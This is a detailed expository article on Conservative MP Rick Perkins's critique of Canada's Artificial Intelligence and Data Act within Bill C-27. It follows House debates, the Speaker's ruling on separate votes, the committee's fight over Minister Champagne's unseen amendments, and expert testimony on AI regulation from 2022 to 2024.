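# Rick Perkins's Conservative opposition to Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

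## Bill C-27 and Perkins's first case against its AI part, June 2022 to June 2023

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the Canadian government's first attempt at a general law on artificial intelligence in the private sector. The Liberal government introduced it on 16 June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, the *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (House of Commons of Canada, 2022), which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The bill went to a House of Commons committee in April 2023 and never became law, because it was still there when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Rick Perkins, a Conservative member of Parliament from Nova Scotia, was among AIDA's most persistent critics.

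Perkins entered politics after a career in business and won the riding of South Shore—St. Margarets in the 2021 general election. As Conservative critic for innovation, he shadowed François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, who sponsored the bill. Perkins was already speaking for his party on the bill when debate opened on 4 November 2022. He said that day that he could disagree with little in Champagne's speech, but he did not think the bill delivered what the speech described.

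### What the bill contained

Bill C-27 contained three proposed statutes. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act would have replaced the privacy rules that Canadian businesses had followed since 2001. The Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act would have created a body to hear appeals of the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and impose penalties. Both were revised from Bill C-11, which the Liberals had introduced in the previous Parliament but failed to pass.

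AIDA had no such predecessor. Champagne's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, drafted it, and the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* presents it as a first step towards a new regulatory system.

According to the Library of Parliament's legislative summary, *Bill C-27*, AIDA applied only to the private sector in international or interprovincial trade. It exempted federal government institutions and anything under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the two intelligence agencies. Within those limits, it covered anyone who designed or developed an AI system, made one available or managed its operation. It defined an AI system broadly. The definition, reproduced in the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Canada's proposed AI law*, included any technology that processes data about human activities at least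 partly autonomously, by machine learning "or another technique", to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions.

Most of the duties applied to "high-impact systems", a term whose meaning depended on regulations that did not yet exist. A company would have had to assess its system against criteria in those regulations. If the system met them, the company would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, and monitor whether its measures worked. It would also have had to publish a plain-language description of the system and notify the minister as soon as feasible if its use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. "Harm" meant physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. "Biased output" meant, roughly, a result that disadvantaged someone without justification on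 a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits.

The minister would have enforced these rules by order. He could have demanded a company's records. If he had reasonable grounds to believe the company had broken the rules, he could have made it pay for an audit and carry out the measures identified in the audit. He could also have ordered a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. An order filed in the Federal Court would have become enforceable as an order of that court. The bill allowed for an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, but the minister would have chosen a senior official for the role and could have delegated powers to them.

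Penalties came in two tiers. These are the ceilings for conviction on indictment, the graver of the two criminal procedures:

| Offence | Company | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| Breaching AIDA's requirements, or obstructing or misleading the minister or an auditor | $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater | Fine at the court's discretion |
| Knowingly using illegally obtained personal information to build or run an AI system; causing serious harm by knowingly or recklessly releasing one; releasing one with intent to defraud | $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater | Fine at the court's discretion, up to five years less a day in prison, or both |

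### The speech of 28 November 2022

Perkins gave his first long speech on the bill on 28 November 2022, and the full text is in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #136 of the 44th Parliament, 1st Session*. Most of it concerned privacy. He wanted the law to rank a person's privacy above commercial interests and thought the bill did the opposite. But he accepted that the old privacy law needed amending, which gave him a reason not to want AIDA to hold up the changes. He called AIDA "a rushed bolt-on bill" and said its presence put the passage of the whole package in doubt.

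The label was fair, because AIDA had no counterpart in Bill C-11 and its only textual link to the rest of Bill C-27 was a shared definition of "personal information". Perkins's Conservative colleague Cathay Wagantall told the House that afternoon that, as she understood it, consultation on AIDA had begun only in June, the month the government tabled it.

Perkins also said that the bill defined "no goals or oversight". He was wrong about goals, since section 4 gave two purposes: to set common requirements for AI systems in international and interprovincial trade, and to prohibit conduct that might seriously harm individuals. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, a 2025 study of AIDA, adds that the bill was in large part explicitly tied to economic development, which is also a goal. His criticism of oversight was stronger, because the minister and the minister's own delegate would have supervised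 the whole scheme.

Perkins's most serious charge was that the bill gave all future law-making power to the minister, "not even to the Governor in Council". The Governor in Council is the federal cabinet acting formally, and it makes most Canadian regulations. Perkins misread the bill. Section 37 let the minister alone make regulations on a short list of administrative matters: what records companies must keep, when and how they must publish descriptions of their systems, and how they must report material harm and publish information that the minister ordered them to release. Section 36 gave everything else to cabinet, including the criteria for a high-impact system. Cabinet would also have designed any scheme of administrative fines and decided when AIDA came into force. Wagantall made the same mistake in her speech, so it may have been a party line.

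A few minutes later, Perkins argued that neither the minister nor cabinet should have the power to regulate anything that the law itself does not define. This objection applies even if cabinet, rather than one minister, makes the regulations, because members of Parliament would still have voted on a law without knowing which systems it governed. It is the usual complaint about framework legislation, meaning a statute that gives an outline and leaves most of the working rules to the executive.

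Others outside his party saw the same gap. In a speech published on openparliament.ca, Green MP Elizabeth May pointed out that the bill defined a high-impact system as one that met the criteria for a high-impact system in regulations nobody had written, and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?" Gilbert + Tobin classed AIDA as an authorising framework that left most of the detail for later.

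Perkins also said that the minister could "investigate violations, determine guilt and impose penalties" without going to any third party. He was roughly right about investigations, given the minister's powers over records and audits, but wrong about determining guilt. A fine under AIDA could follow only from criminal proceedings before a court, and an accused company could defend itself by showing due diligence. Administrative fines, which need no criminal trial, might have made his description more accurate, but the bill only allowed cabinet to create them. The minister still had considerable powers that did not require a judge: to order an audit, order changes, shut down a dangerous system, and publicly name a company that broke the rules.

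Perkins also overstated the penalties. He told the House that "massive financial and jail penalties" extended down to developers and university researchers, for breaches the statute left undefined. Breaking the requirements that depended on future regulations carried only fines. Prison was possible for the offences in the second row of the table, which the bill itself defined, and each of them required knowledge, recklessness or intent to defraud.

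Whether AIDA covered university researchers is less clear. Its list of exemptions did not mention them, but its regulatory duties covered only activities "carried out in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce". *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) shows the original clauses containing that wording beside the government's later changes. Under that wording, a professor who trained a model for a journal article would probably have had no duties under the act, but one who developed a product for a company selling across provincial borders might well have been covered and could have faced a personal fine.

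Perkins also predicted that AIDA would drive AI work out of Canada, to "countries with clearer government legislation". The text of the bill cannot settle whether he was right, and he offered no evidence from companies or investors. The Liberals had none for the opposite view. Shortly before he spoke, Ya'ara Saks, a Liberal parliamentary secretary, had told the House that common national rules would spur innovation and that AIDA would work alongside the European Union's planned AI law. The mechanism behind Perkins's prediction is plausible. A firm that cannot tell whether its product is "high-impact" cannot estimate the cost of complying, and it knows it could be fined a share of its worldwide revenue.

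In an answer after the speech, also on openparliament.ca, Perkins said that AI needed a legal structure, but with much more of the detail in the bill. His example of what worried him was AI-directed bombing. His seatmate, Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois, was unconvinced and thought that voting to keep an imperfect bill from reaching committee suggested that the Conservatives might be under the influence of large corporations that would prefer no rules.

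### The case for a flexible law

Champagne had answered the framework objection before Perkins raised it. Opening the debate on 4 November, in a speech recorded in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), he said that AIDA was built to "grow and evolve over time". He said Parliament would draw clear lines around the worst conduct at once, and regulations worked out with industry and civil society would keep up with the technology. He also praised the existing privacy act, whose principles had guided businesses for more than 20 years while technology changed dramatically. He cited those 20 years again before the industry committee on 26 September 2023, arguing that a law based on principles lasts longer than one that tries to list everything.

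The privacy act is an awkward precedent, though. Parliament passed its principles as a schedule to the statute, and businesses could apply them to products that nobody had imagined in 2001. AIDA as tabled had no comparable principle for deciding what counted as high-impact. Champagne also used the same 20 years to argue that the privacy act was out of date, because it came before the iPhone and Facebook.

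Even so, the case for flexibility had some merit. OpenAI released ChatGPT two days after Perkins's speech, and if Parliament had fixed a list of high-impact systems that November, it could easily have left out ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT and Rempel Garner's objection

Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative from Calgary, built her speech of 20 April 2023 on ChatGPT's release. In openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #181 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*, she compares reading AIDA four months after that release to reading a law for scribes and calligraphers four months after the printing press arrived. She argued that large language models had gone well beyond what the drafters probably had in mind and that far more people were using them. She wanted the government to shelve AIDA and start again in public.

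Like Perkins, she objected that the bill moved rule-making behind closed doors, and that it focused on punishment and offered little on Canada's place in an AI-driven economy. But her main point was that final regulations were years away, while the technology was changing, as she put it, on what felt like an hourly basis.

Her remedies also went further than anything Perkins had proposed. She raised the idea of an international AI agency and suggested pausing the deployment of new systems until governments had something like the clinical trials used for drugs. She and Senator Colin Deacon were setting up a working group open to members of every party in both chambers.

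The two Conservatives did not fully agree on what a better law would look like. Perkins wanted the key terms defined in the statute. Rempel Garner warned that rigid definitions would soon be out of date and asked for a fast, flexible approach to regulation. This was close to what Champagne said he was offering, but she disagreed with him about who should adapt the rules and wanted Parliament and the public involved throughout.

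Calling the text itself "obsolete" was too strong, because its definition of an AI system already included systems that generate content and so would have covered ChatGPT. Whether the main duties would have applied to ChatGPT depended on the criteria for high-impact systems, which were missing. The government conceded part of her point in November 2023, when it proposed separate duties for general-purpose systems.

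### One bill, two votes

By then the opposition had won a partial separation. On 22 November 2022 the New Democratic member for New Westminster—Burnaby asked the Speaker to let the House vote on AIDA separately from the two privacy statutes under Standing Order 69.1, which lets the Speaker divide the question when a bill combines matters that are not closely related. The Conservative House leader and Perkins supported him, and Perkins told the Speaker that regulating a new industry had nothing to do with privacy protection. A parliamentary secretary replied for the government that privacy was the theme of the whole bill, and that members could not weigh the dangers of AI to personal information if they took the parts separately.

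Speaker Anthony Rota ruled on 28 November, about two hours after Perkins had finished speaking. According to the text of the ruling on openparliament.ca, Rota accepted the government's view that the bill had a common theme, the use and protection of personal information, but found almost no cross-references between AIDA and the privacy statutes. He ordered two votes at second reading, the stage at which the House decides on a bill's principle: one on the privacy statutes and one on AIDA.

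Rota made clear that this divided the vote but not the bill. Members could now reject AIDA and keep the privacy reforms. If both votes passed, Bill C-27 would go as a single bill to one committee, which would have to report on all of it. Dividing the bill itself would have produced separate bills, each with its own study and timetable, so a fight over AI could not have held up privacy reform.

Both parts of the bill passed second reading on 24 April 2023. The House of Commons of Canada's *Journals No. 183* (2023) records votes of 205 to 109 for the privacy statutes and 203 to 112 for AIDA. The Liberals, the Bloc Québécois, the New Democrats and the Greens supported the privacy statutes, and only the Conservatives opposed them, according to openparliament.ca's *2nd reading of Bill C-27*.

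Only one member, the independent Kevin Vuong, used the separate votes to support the privacy statutes and oppose AIDA. Perkins voted against both. He had said in November that the privacy statutes needed considerable amendment in committee, so his vote fits his stated position, but it also means that AIDA was not his only objection to the bill.

### The motion to split the bill

On 15 June 2023, while the bill awaited study at the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, the Conservatives put forward Motion No. 426, which asked the House to have the committee divide Bill C-27 into three. In openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #214 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*, Perkins argues that each statute deserved its own study and vote, and says that he had been talking to the committee's chair about holding separate hearings on each. His colleague Ryan Williams added that AIDA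 dealt with harm to individuals but not with collective harms, such as threats to democracy, and that it left out the government's own uses of AI. Perkins had not stressed either gap.

On AIDA, Perkins repeated that the minister would define the technology, set the rules and levy the fines, which was no more accurate than it had been in November. He also made a new comparison with the United States and Britain, which he said were letting the departments that already understood an industry regulate AI within it, whereas AIDA put a central authority under the industry department. He agreed with another Conservative, Dan Albas, that AIDA would push companies out of the country. Albas expected them to go to the United States because it had no AI legislation, while Perkins had said in November that they would leave for places where the legislation was clearer. Both explanations could be true of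 different firms, but they suggest different remedies.

Kevin Lamoureux, speaking for the government, called the motion another filibuster. Yves Perron of the Bloc also saw it as a delaying tactic, though he said he understood the argument for dividing the bill and thought the committee could decide how to organise its study.

The debate stopped at 2 p.m. for members' statements, without a vote. The bill was not split, and on 30 November 2023 members debated another motion to split it, this time into one bill on privacy and one on AI (openparliament.ca, 2023).

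## The dispute with Minister Champagne over unseen amendments, September to November 2023

The Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) began its study of Bill C-27 on 26 September 2023, five months after the House had sent it the bill. Champagne was the first witness. He told members that the government had listened to its critics and would amend the bill in eight areas. Three were about privacy. The other five were about AIDA, and he set them out in this order, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 086* (2023):

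1. The bill would define classes of high-impact system, such as those that make important decisions about loans or jobs.
2. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT would have their own duties.
3. Companies that develop AI systems would have different duties from those that deploy them.
4. The AI and data commissioner would have a stronger and clearer role, and could share information with other regulators.
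5. Key definitions would line up with the European Union's AI Act and with the rules of other advanced economies.

Champagne did not hand out any wording. Perkins, who had the first question, said he hoped Champagne would table the amendments that day so that witnesses could discuss whether they worked. Champagne said he was not "the master of procedure" but that this was certainly the intention. A few minutes later Brian Masse, the New Democrat on the committee, raised a point of order about the missing text. Champagne gave a different answer this time, saying the text would come at clause-by-clause review, the stage after witness testimony when members vote on changes to each clause.

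### Why the wording mattered

INDU had planned about 13 meetings with four or five witnesses at each, so some 60 people were preparing to comment on a bill that the minister had just said he would change. Masse pointed out that the committee had asked these groups to propose amendments, and he said two days later that some of them paid lawyers to do the drafting. Now they would have to respond to Champagne's speech, which Masse joked that he should perhaps put into ChatGPT to write the amendments. He also warned that an amendment can fail on technical grounds even if everyone likes the idea. Liberals had once ruled the government's own amendments to one of his bills out of order.

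Champagne replied that he was trying to save time, because otherwise members would spend hours arguing for things he already meant to do. This was a fair point, since witnesses were better off knowing the government's direction before they testified than after. He promised a letter with more detail, and the exact wording "as quickly as possible".

It was unclear whether the amendments had been drafted. Champagne told Sébastien Lemire of the Bloc Québécois that he understood members needed a draft and that he already had one. But the law professor Michael Geist (2023) wrote the next day that the department had yet to draft the amendments, and on 28 September the minister's parliamentary secretary, Ryan Turnbull, said the same. Champagne may have meant an outline, but his remark gave the opposition good reason to think he was withholding something.

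### The votes of 28 September

The next witness, Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne, read his opening statement, but no member asked him a question about it. Conservative member Brad Vis used the first turn to move that INDU order the minister to produce the amendments and related briefing notes and memos within five business days. The argument over the motion took up the rest of the meeting.

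The Liberals had five voting members besides the chair, and the opposition had six: four Conservatives, Masse and Lemire, so the Conservatives lost if Lemire sided with the Liberals.

Perkins moved to pause the study until the amendments arrived, and Masse supported him. Lemire was also angry with Champagne, partly because he had learned from the media about a voluntary AI code that the minister announced the day after testifying. But he voted no because he wanted to hear the witnesses. The motion failed 5 to 6, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2023).

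Perkins nearly won the vote. The Liberal Sonia Sidhu answered "yes" when the clerk called her name, then said she had only been confirming her presence and was against. The chair, Joël Lightbound, treated the "yes" as a vote in favour, which would have given Perkins his pause by 6 to 5. Lightbound then asked for unanimous consent to let her change her vote. Perkins had disputed her explanation, but no one refused consent.

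Turnbull then proposed softening Vis's motion by dropping the briefing notes and memos, replacing the deadline with "when they are available", and asking the minister to return to speak to the amendments. Perkins liked the narrower scope but said an open date would let the government wait until clause-by-clause review. He moved to restore the five-business-day deadline and won 6 to 5, this time with Lemire's support. The full production order passed by the same margin.

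The Liberals thought the opposition was punishing Champagne for listening. Turnbull said in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 087* (2023) that Champagne had only shown he was open to changes, and asked whether Perkins would submit his own amendments on the same timetable. Francis Drouin added that members, not ministers, move amendments in committee, usually after hearing the evidence.

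Drouin was right about the procedure, but Turnbull's account of the testimony was too mild. Champagne had said, "These are the amendments that we are proposing to the bill", and no witness could sensibly ignore that. Perkins also exaggerated. He counted ten amendments instead of eight, and he based his claim that they existed on conversations around the table.

### A letter instead of a text

On 29 September Champagne's office told The Hill Times that it would not provide the full text until the study was complete and would send a letter instead. The letter, dated 3 October, met the deadline but contained no draft amendments. It gave an account of the consultations followed by details of each proposal, according to *Details on proposed amendments to Canada's Bill C-27* (2023), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG.

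The letter did contain new information about AIDA. The rules for high-impact systems would apply to tools used in health care, policing, justice and employment decisions, and to content moderation and search algorithms (Hemmadi, 2023, *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications*). Champagne also wrote that his officials were still drafting the amendments with the Department of Justice. The Canadian managing director of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the letter "a bit of a stalling tactic" in the association's newsletter (IAPP, 2023).

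INDU discussed the letter with department officials on 17 October. Perkins asked one of them, Mark Schaan, which words would change in clause 5, the purpose clause of the proposed privacy law. That clause set out people's right to privacy alongside organisations' need to use personal information. Schaan thought the drafters would probably describe the right as "fundamental". He said organisations could not then meet their needs at the expense of privacy, but Perkins replied that this would not be written in the clause.

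This exchange, in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #89 for Industry, Science and Technology*, best illustrates Perkins's complaint. Champagne's letter promised to "qualify the right to privacy as a fundamental right", which could describe either a clause that puts privacy first or one that leaves the old balance in place. A witness would need the wording to know which.

Turnbull argued that the letter had more detail than members would get from "the legalese of actual amendments". He had a point, since a draft amendment tells the reader to replace certain lines on a certain page and can be close to unreadable without an explanation. But judges would apply the wording, as Perkins said, and a lawyer cannot look for loopholes in a summary.

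### How INDU cut down Perkins's motion

Perkins then moved a much tougher order. It would have:

- renewed the invitation to Champagne and, if he did not accept within a week, asked the House for power to order him to appear;
- summoned his deputy minister, Simon Kennedy;
- required the draft text of every amendment by 19 October, two days later;
- required the draft and final speaking notes for Champagne's testimony;
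- required Parliament's own lawyers to hand over any matching amendments they had drafted for Liberal members, with the names removed; and
- stopped all meetings on the bill until everyone had complied.

Perkins called this a compromise because he could instead have accused the minister of breaching the committee's privileges. It was not much of a compromise, since INDU had already refused in September to stop the study. His speech, also on openparliament.ca, was more accommodating than his motion. In it, he wanted the three privacy amendments at once but would wait six weeks for the five on AIDA, which he accepted were more complicated.

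Perkins also compared the letter with Champagne's testimony point by point and found some real differences. For example, Champagne had told INDU that the government would strengthen the commissioner's role, but in the letter he wrote only that it "would support amendments" to clarify that role. Perkins was wrong, however, to say that the letter left the duties for general-purpose systems to regulations. He had just read out a line promising amendments to create those duties.

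Masse wanted the text but did not want the minister back for "another Abbott and Costello skit". His first attempt to trim the motion ended in a 5 to 5 tie, and the chair voted against it. Ryan Williams, a Conservative, then moved to delete the halt to meetings, which passed 6 to 5, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2023) for that day. Perkins voted to remove his own halt. The Liberals voted to keep it although they had wanted the hearings to continue, perhaps because they hoped to defeat the whole motion.

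Masse then made another proposal, which dropped every demand except the one for draft texts, limited that demand to Part 1 of the bill (the new privacy law), and set the deadline at 20 October. Perkins agreed, though he said he still wanted to question the deputy minister at some point. The committee adopted the change and then the order itself, both by 11 to 0.

The final order kept Perkins's preamble, so the Liberals voted to declare the committee "deeply concerned about the contradictions in the Minister's oral and written evidence". But it did not require the text of any AIDA amendments. The September order had set a deadline for those amendments too, which Perkins had now given up, promising to be patient.

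Champagne sent the privacy amendments on 20 October, three days after the vote, in a letter published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023). He warned that they had not had a full legal review. The government added one word to clause 5, "fundamental", and left the wording on organisations' needs unchanged, as Perkins had suspected.

### The 300 meetings

Champagne had also told INDU in September that his office and department had held more than 300 meetings about the bill with academics, businesses and civil society. The Conservative Bernard Généreux doubted the consultation was broad enough and said nobody he had spoken to had been consulted. On 9 November the committee adopted a motion asking for details of the meetings.

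Champagne (2023) replied on 21 November with a list of 314 meetings, so his figure was accurate. The meetings ran from 23 June 2022 to 25 September 2023, all after he had introduced the bill. Schaan had already said so on 17 October. He had also described earlier public consultations, but those were about data and privacy law. The list supports the Conservative complaint that the government consulted on AIDA only after writing it, although it does not rule out consultation before June 2022.

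The number of meetings is also a poor measure of how many groups the government heard from. Microsoft and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner each had 15 meetings to themselves, while the Canadian Civil Liberties Association had one. Six entries were round tables on the voluntary code. Most entries give no subject, so there is no way to count how many dealt with AIDA. Champagne attended two meetings, one with his AI advisory council and one with the e-commerce company Shopify.

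### The AIDA amendments arrive

Near the end of the privacy hearings, Perkins raised the missing amendments again, and Lightbound promised to ask the department about them. The text reached INDU on 28 November, nine weeks after Champagne had announced the amendments and exactly six weeks after Perkins had offered to wait that long. The package from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) contained 14 draft motions and a 12-page guide explaining them.

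The main change was a schedule of uses. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell into one of seven classes:

1. decisions about employment, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal;
2. decisions about whether to provide a person with services, of what type, at what cost and in what order of priority;
3. processing biometric information to identify people, except to confirm their identity with their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
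4. moderating or ranking content on online platforms, including search engines and social media;
5. health care and emergency services, except for medical devices that other rules already covered;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them; and
7. helping police and other peace officers enforce the law.

This largely met Perkins's 2022 demand for a definition in the law itself. Cabinet could still have added, changed or removed classes by regulation, but only after considering set factors, such as the severity of the harm and whether another law already dealt with it.

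Before releasing a general-purpose system, a company would have had to assess the foreseeable harms, take measures against them and test those measures. It would also have had to make its best efforts to make the system's output identifiable as AI-generated, and have a third party check its compliance. For high-impact systems, the amendments split the duties among those who supplied the underlying model, those who put the system on the market and those who ran it. A company running either kind of system would have had to shut it down if it caused serious harm, and could have restarted it only with new safeguards.

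These duties applied only once someone made a model or system available commercially or put it to commercial use. The guide says companies would not have to show compliance during research and development, which largely answered Perkins's concern about university researchers.

The amendments addressed his complaint about oversight less fully. The commissioner, rather than the minister, would have investigated companies, with powers to enter their premises and test their systems. If the minister asked for an audit without reasonable grounds, the commissioner would have had to refuse. But the commissioner would still have worked inside the minister's department, and the minister would have kept the power to order a system shut down. Regulations would also have set much of the detail, including what human oversight a system needed and who was qualified to check a company's compliance.

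The September order had also asked Champagne to return and discuss the amendments. In his November letter, he offered to send officials to explain the technical points. It is unclear whether he ever returned to discuss the AIDA text himself. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Industry, Science and Technology (INDU)* (2024) concerns a visit on 3 October 2024, more than ten months after the letter.

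In December 2023, civil society organisations asked INDU to restart its AIDA hearings and invite witnesses back to testify on the amendments (BCCLA, *AIDA Civil Society Letter to INDU HoC Committee*, 2023). They also wanted the committee and the House to send AIDA back for full public consultation, which went further than anything Perkins had asked for that autumn.

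## What Perkins asked expert witnesses about AI risk and regulation, October 2023 to February 2024

INDU kept hearing witnesses while its members argued over the amendments, and for more than two months after the AIDA text arrived. Perkins usually had about six minutes to question each panel of lawyers, researchers, campaigners or companies. He used more of that time to ask what kind of law Parliament should write and who should decide its details than to ask how dangerous AI might be.

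In late October 2023 Perkins questioned David Fraser, a lawyer at McInnes Cooper. He said AIDA set out no public policy and amounted to "Trust us; we'll do it all in regulation", according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence of meeting #91 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He then asked why Fraser thought the bill might be open to a challenge under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

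Fraser's answer was about a different part of the constitution, the division of powers between Ottawa and the provinces. He said Parliament had very little jurisdiction over a computer scientist at the University of Toronto or a small company in Nova Scotia using an AI system. He expected significant gaps in what AIDA could cover. Perkins could not have closed them by adding detail to the bill. Fraser's answer also weakened Perkins's earlier warning that AIDA would punish university researchers.

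In December Perkins asked Bianca Wylie, who works on digital governance at Digital Public, what the alternative was to "one major Ottawa super agency". She wanted the government to first ask the people who already oversaw banking, health care and cars what problems they were seeing, and then write new rules only for what existing law missed. In June Perkins had praised Britain and the United States for doing something similar. But when he asked whether a future law should set out every level of AI, from repetitive office tasks upwards, Wylie said that was the wrong approach. She described AI as pattern matching and advanced statistics, and said harm always depended on context.

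According to the record of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, Perkins also told her that AIDA did not mention human rights or personal privacy. This was wrong, because the bill defined biased output and made it an offence to use illegally obtained personal information.

### Scallops and surf clams

On 5 February 2024, Perkins questioned four witnesses who all wanted Parliament to go ahead with AIDA and improve it. Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, co-chaired the government's AI advisory council. Elissa Strome, who ran the national AI strategy at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, was a member of the council. Ignacio Cofone and Catherine Régis were law professors.

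Perkins first asked Bengio whether the new duties for general-purpose systems went too far. A company in Perkins's riding was training AI to tell a scallop from a surf clam. He thought this use was about business efficiency and was not "high impact", but he believed the general-purpose rules would cover it.

Bengio told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that he thought general-purpose systems could be the most dangerous kind if misused, and that their potential harms were the most uncertain (*Evidence, Number 108*, 2024). He thought stricter oversight would also encourage developers to build specialised systems, which most users in business, science and medicine wanted anyway. He said a developer could make a large language model much less risky by narrowing it to one kind of question.

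Perkins's example does not fit his argument, because a general-purpose system can be used for many tasks and the shellfish sorter had only one. It also fell outside the seven high-impact classes. Two days later Perkins said the general-purpose rules would apply if the company sold its system to others, but selling it would not have given it more uses. If Fraser was right, a small Nova Scotia firm using such a tool might have been outside federal jurisdiction.

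On 7 February, Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services pointed out that the high-impact class for police work might include autocorrect on a traffic ticket. She also mentioned video calls for job interviews, where AI may only blur the background. These systems could have counted as high-impact because of where people used them, even though they made no important decisions about anyone.

### Harms to groups

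Perkins then asked Cofone how AIDA should cover harm to groups. Cofone thought the bill's focus on harm to individuals could leave out most of what the law was meant to address. He gave the example of a biased hiring system, where a rejected applicant would struggle to prove that bias was why they weren't hired, but the pattern might be clear across all applicants. He said the same problem arose with misinformation and with systems that misrepresent minorities.

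AIDA dealt with biased output separately, but Cofone thought its definition of biased output might also miss some kinds of systemic discrimination. He wanted the definition of harm to cover communities, as the federal government's directive on its own automated decisions already did. On 5 December, a witness had told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2023) that the definition of harm was so individualised that it left the law "effectively toothless".

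Perkins said he looked forward to seeing Cofone's draft amendment. He had left this subject to Ryan Williams the previous June. His interest in it shows that he was open to having AIDA recognise more kinds of harm, even though he wanted it to cover fewer systems.

### An imperfect law now or a better one later

Bengio thought AI with superhuman abilities might arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. He told INDU that an imperfect law that regulators could adapt was better than no law or a long delay. Perkins said he never liked passing an imperfect bill, especially one this important, and saw no merit in Canada being first. He thought Parliament would probably not return to the subject for "five to 10 years", leaving the department with a "blank cheque" in the meantime.

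Bengio could accept a flawed AIDA because officials would be able to change the rules without waiting for Parliament, but Perkins worried about giving them that power.

Perkins's estimate of five to ten years was reasonable, given the age of the existing privacy act. But it also supports Bengio's side, because if Parliament deals with a subject that rarely, defeating AIDA could leave Canada without an AI law for years. Brian Masse of the New Democrats made this point two days later, saying that having no legislation could mean waiting upwards of five years.

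Bengio did not want to leave everything to later regulations either. He thought enforcement was about two years away, so he wanted some duties to apply as soon as AIDA passed. Developers of the most capable systems would have to register them, give the government their safety assessments, and show that each system was safe before they finished training it. He also wanted the high-impact list to include systems that threatened national security, such as those that criminals could easily adapt for cyber-attacks or weapons. These additions would have put more of the law in the statute, as Perkins wanted, but made it much stricter for the largest developers.

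Other witnesses were closer to Perkins on delay. Wylie had told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in December that it was false to think "something is better than nothing", and she wanted the committee to remove AIDA from the bill. Jim Balsillie, founder of the Centre for Digital Rights and former co-leader of the company behind BlackBerry, said on 14 February that having no legislation was better than having bad legislation, but that Canada needed to regulate AI quickly.

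Requiring Parliament to review AIDA after it passed was one way to meet Perkins's objection without defeating the bill. Andrew Clement, a retired University of Toronto professor who had contributed to the Centre for Digital Rights' report on the bill, preferred to send AIDA back for redrafting. If it went ahead, he wanted a mandatory review cycle with public consultation. Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher, proposed regular reviews by a parliamentary committee, starting one year after AIDA came into force, with the minister obliged to respond within 90 days. Masse suggested a permanent joint committee of the House and Senate. Cofone and Régis agreed, Strome thought it would be helpful, and Bengio said he did not know enough law to answer.

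### Principles in the statute

Perkins's alternative was for AIDA to state a few principles for all AI, whether or not a system was high-impact, as the Canada Health Act does for health care. That act sets five conditions that provincial health insurance must meet to receive full federal funding: public administration, comprehensiveness, universality, portability and accessibility. Perkins suggested transparency as one principle for AI and asked the panel for the others.

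Strome said there was already broad international agreement, and gave him four:

- fairness, so that AI does not discriminate;
- accountability of developers for the effects of their systems;
- transparency, so that people can examine how a system reaches its decisions; and
- privacy.

The chair then stopped Perkins, who was well over his time, before the other witnesses could answer. Bengio returned to the question a few minutes later, during a Liberal member's turn, and added that products the law allowed should not make it easy to cause major harm, such as a threat to national security.

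A list like this would have given Parliament something definite to vote on, and people could have judged later regulations against it. But the shellfish company still would not have known whether it had any duties, because "fairness" can be as hard to apply as "high-impact". The Canada Health Act is also an imperfect model because it attaches conditions to money for provinces, whereas a company facing a fine needs to know fairly precisely what the law forbids.

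Bengio also favoured a law based on principles. He warned members against putting a lot of detail in the statute, because the technology and its misuses would change. He seemed to think AIDA already took this approach, but Clement disagreed. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence of meeting #107 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Clement rejects Champagne's claim that AIDA was based on principles and asks for widely accepted principles in the legislation itself. Perkins was right to agree with Clement, because the bill gave purposes and duties but no general principles like those on Strome's list.

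### The technology companies

On 7 February INDU heard from Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Perkins first asked whether the government had consulted any of them before it introduced the bill. Three said no, and Google's witness said she knew of no consultation. Perkins called this shocking.

He added, less convincingly, that most of the minister's 300 meetings since then had been "with academics and think tanks". In December he had told Wylie almost the opposite, that 216 of the meetings were basically with big business and only 28 with academics. His December version was much closer to the truth. Clement counted 223 meetings with business organisations, 36 of them with American technology giants, and nine with Canadian civil society groups. The four companies had missed the drafting, but they had plenty of chances to comment afterwards.

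Perkins next asked how Canada could make its rules compatible with those of countries that had no AI legislation. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 109* (2024), Rachel Curran of Meta says the original bill was a high-level framework that would have let Canada match its regulations to whatever other countries agreed on. She says the problem was Champagne's amendments, which settled questions that governments were still discussing and could "box Canada into" unusual rules.

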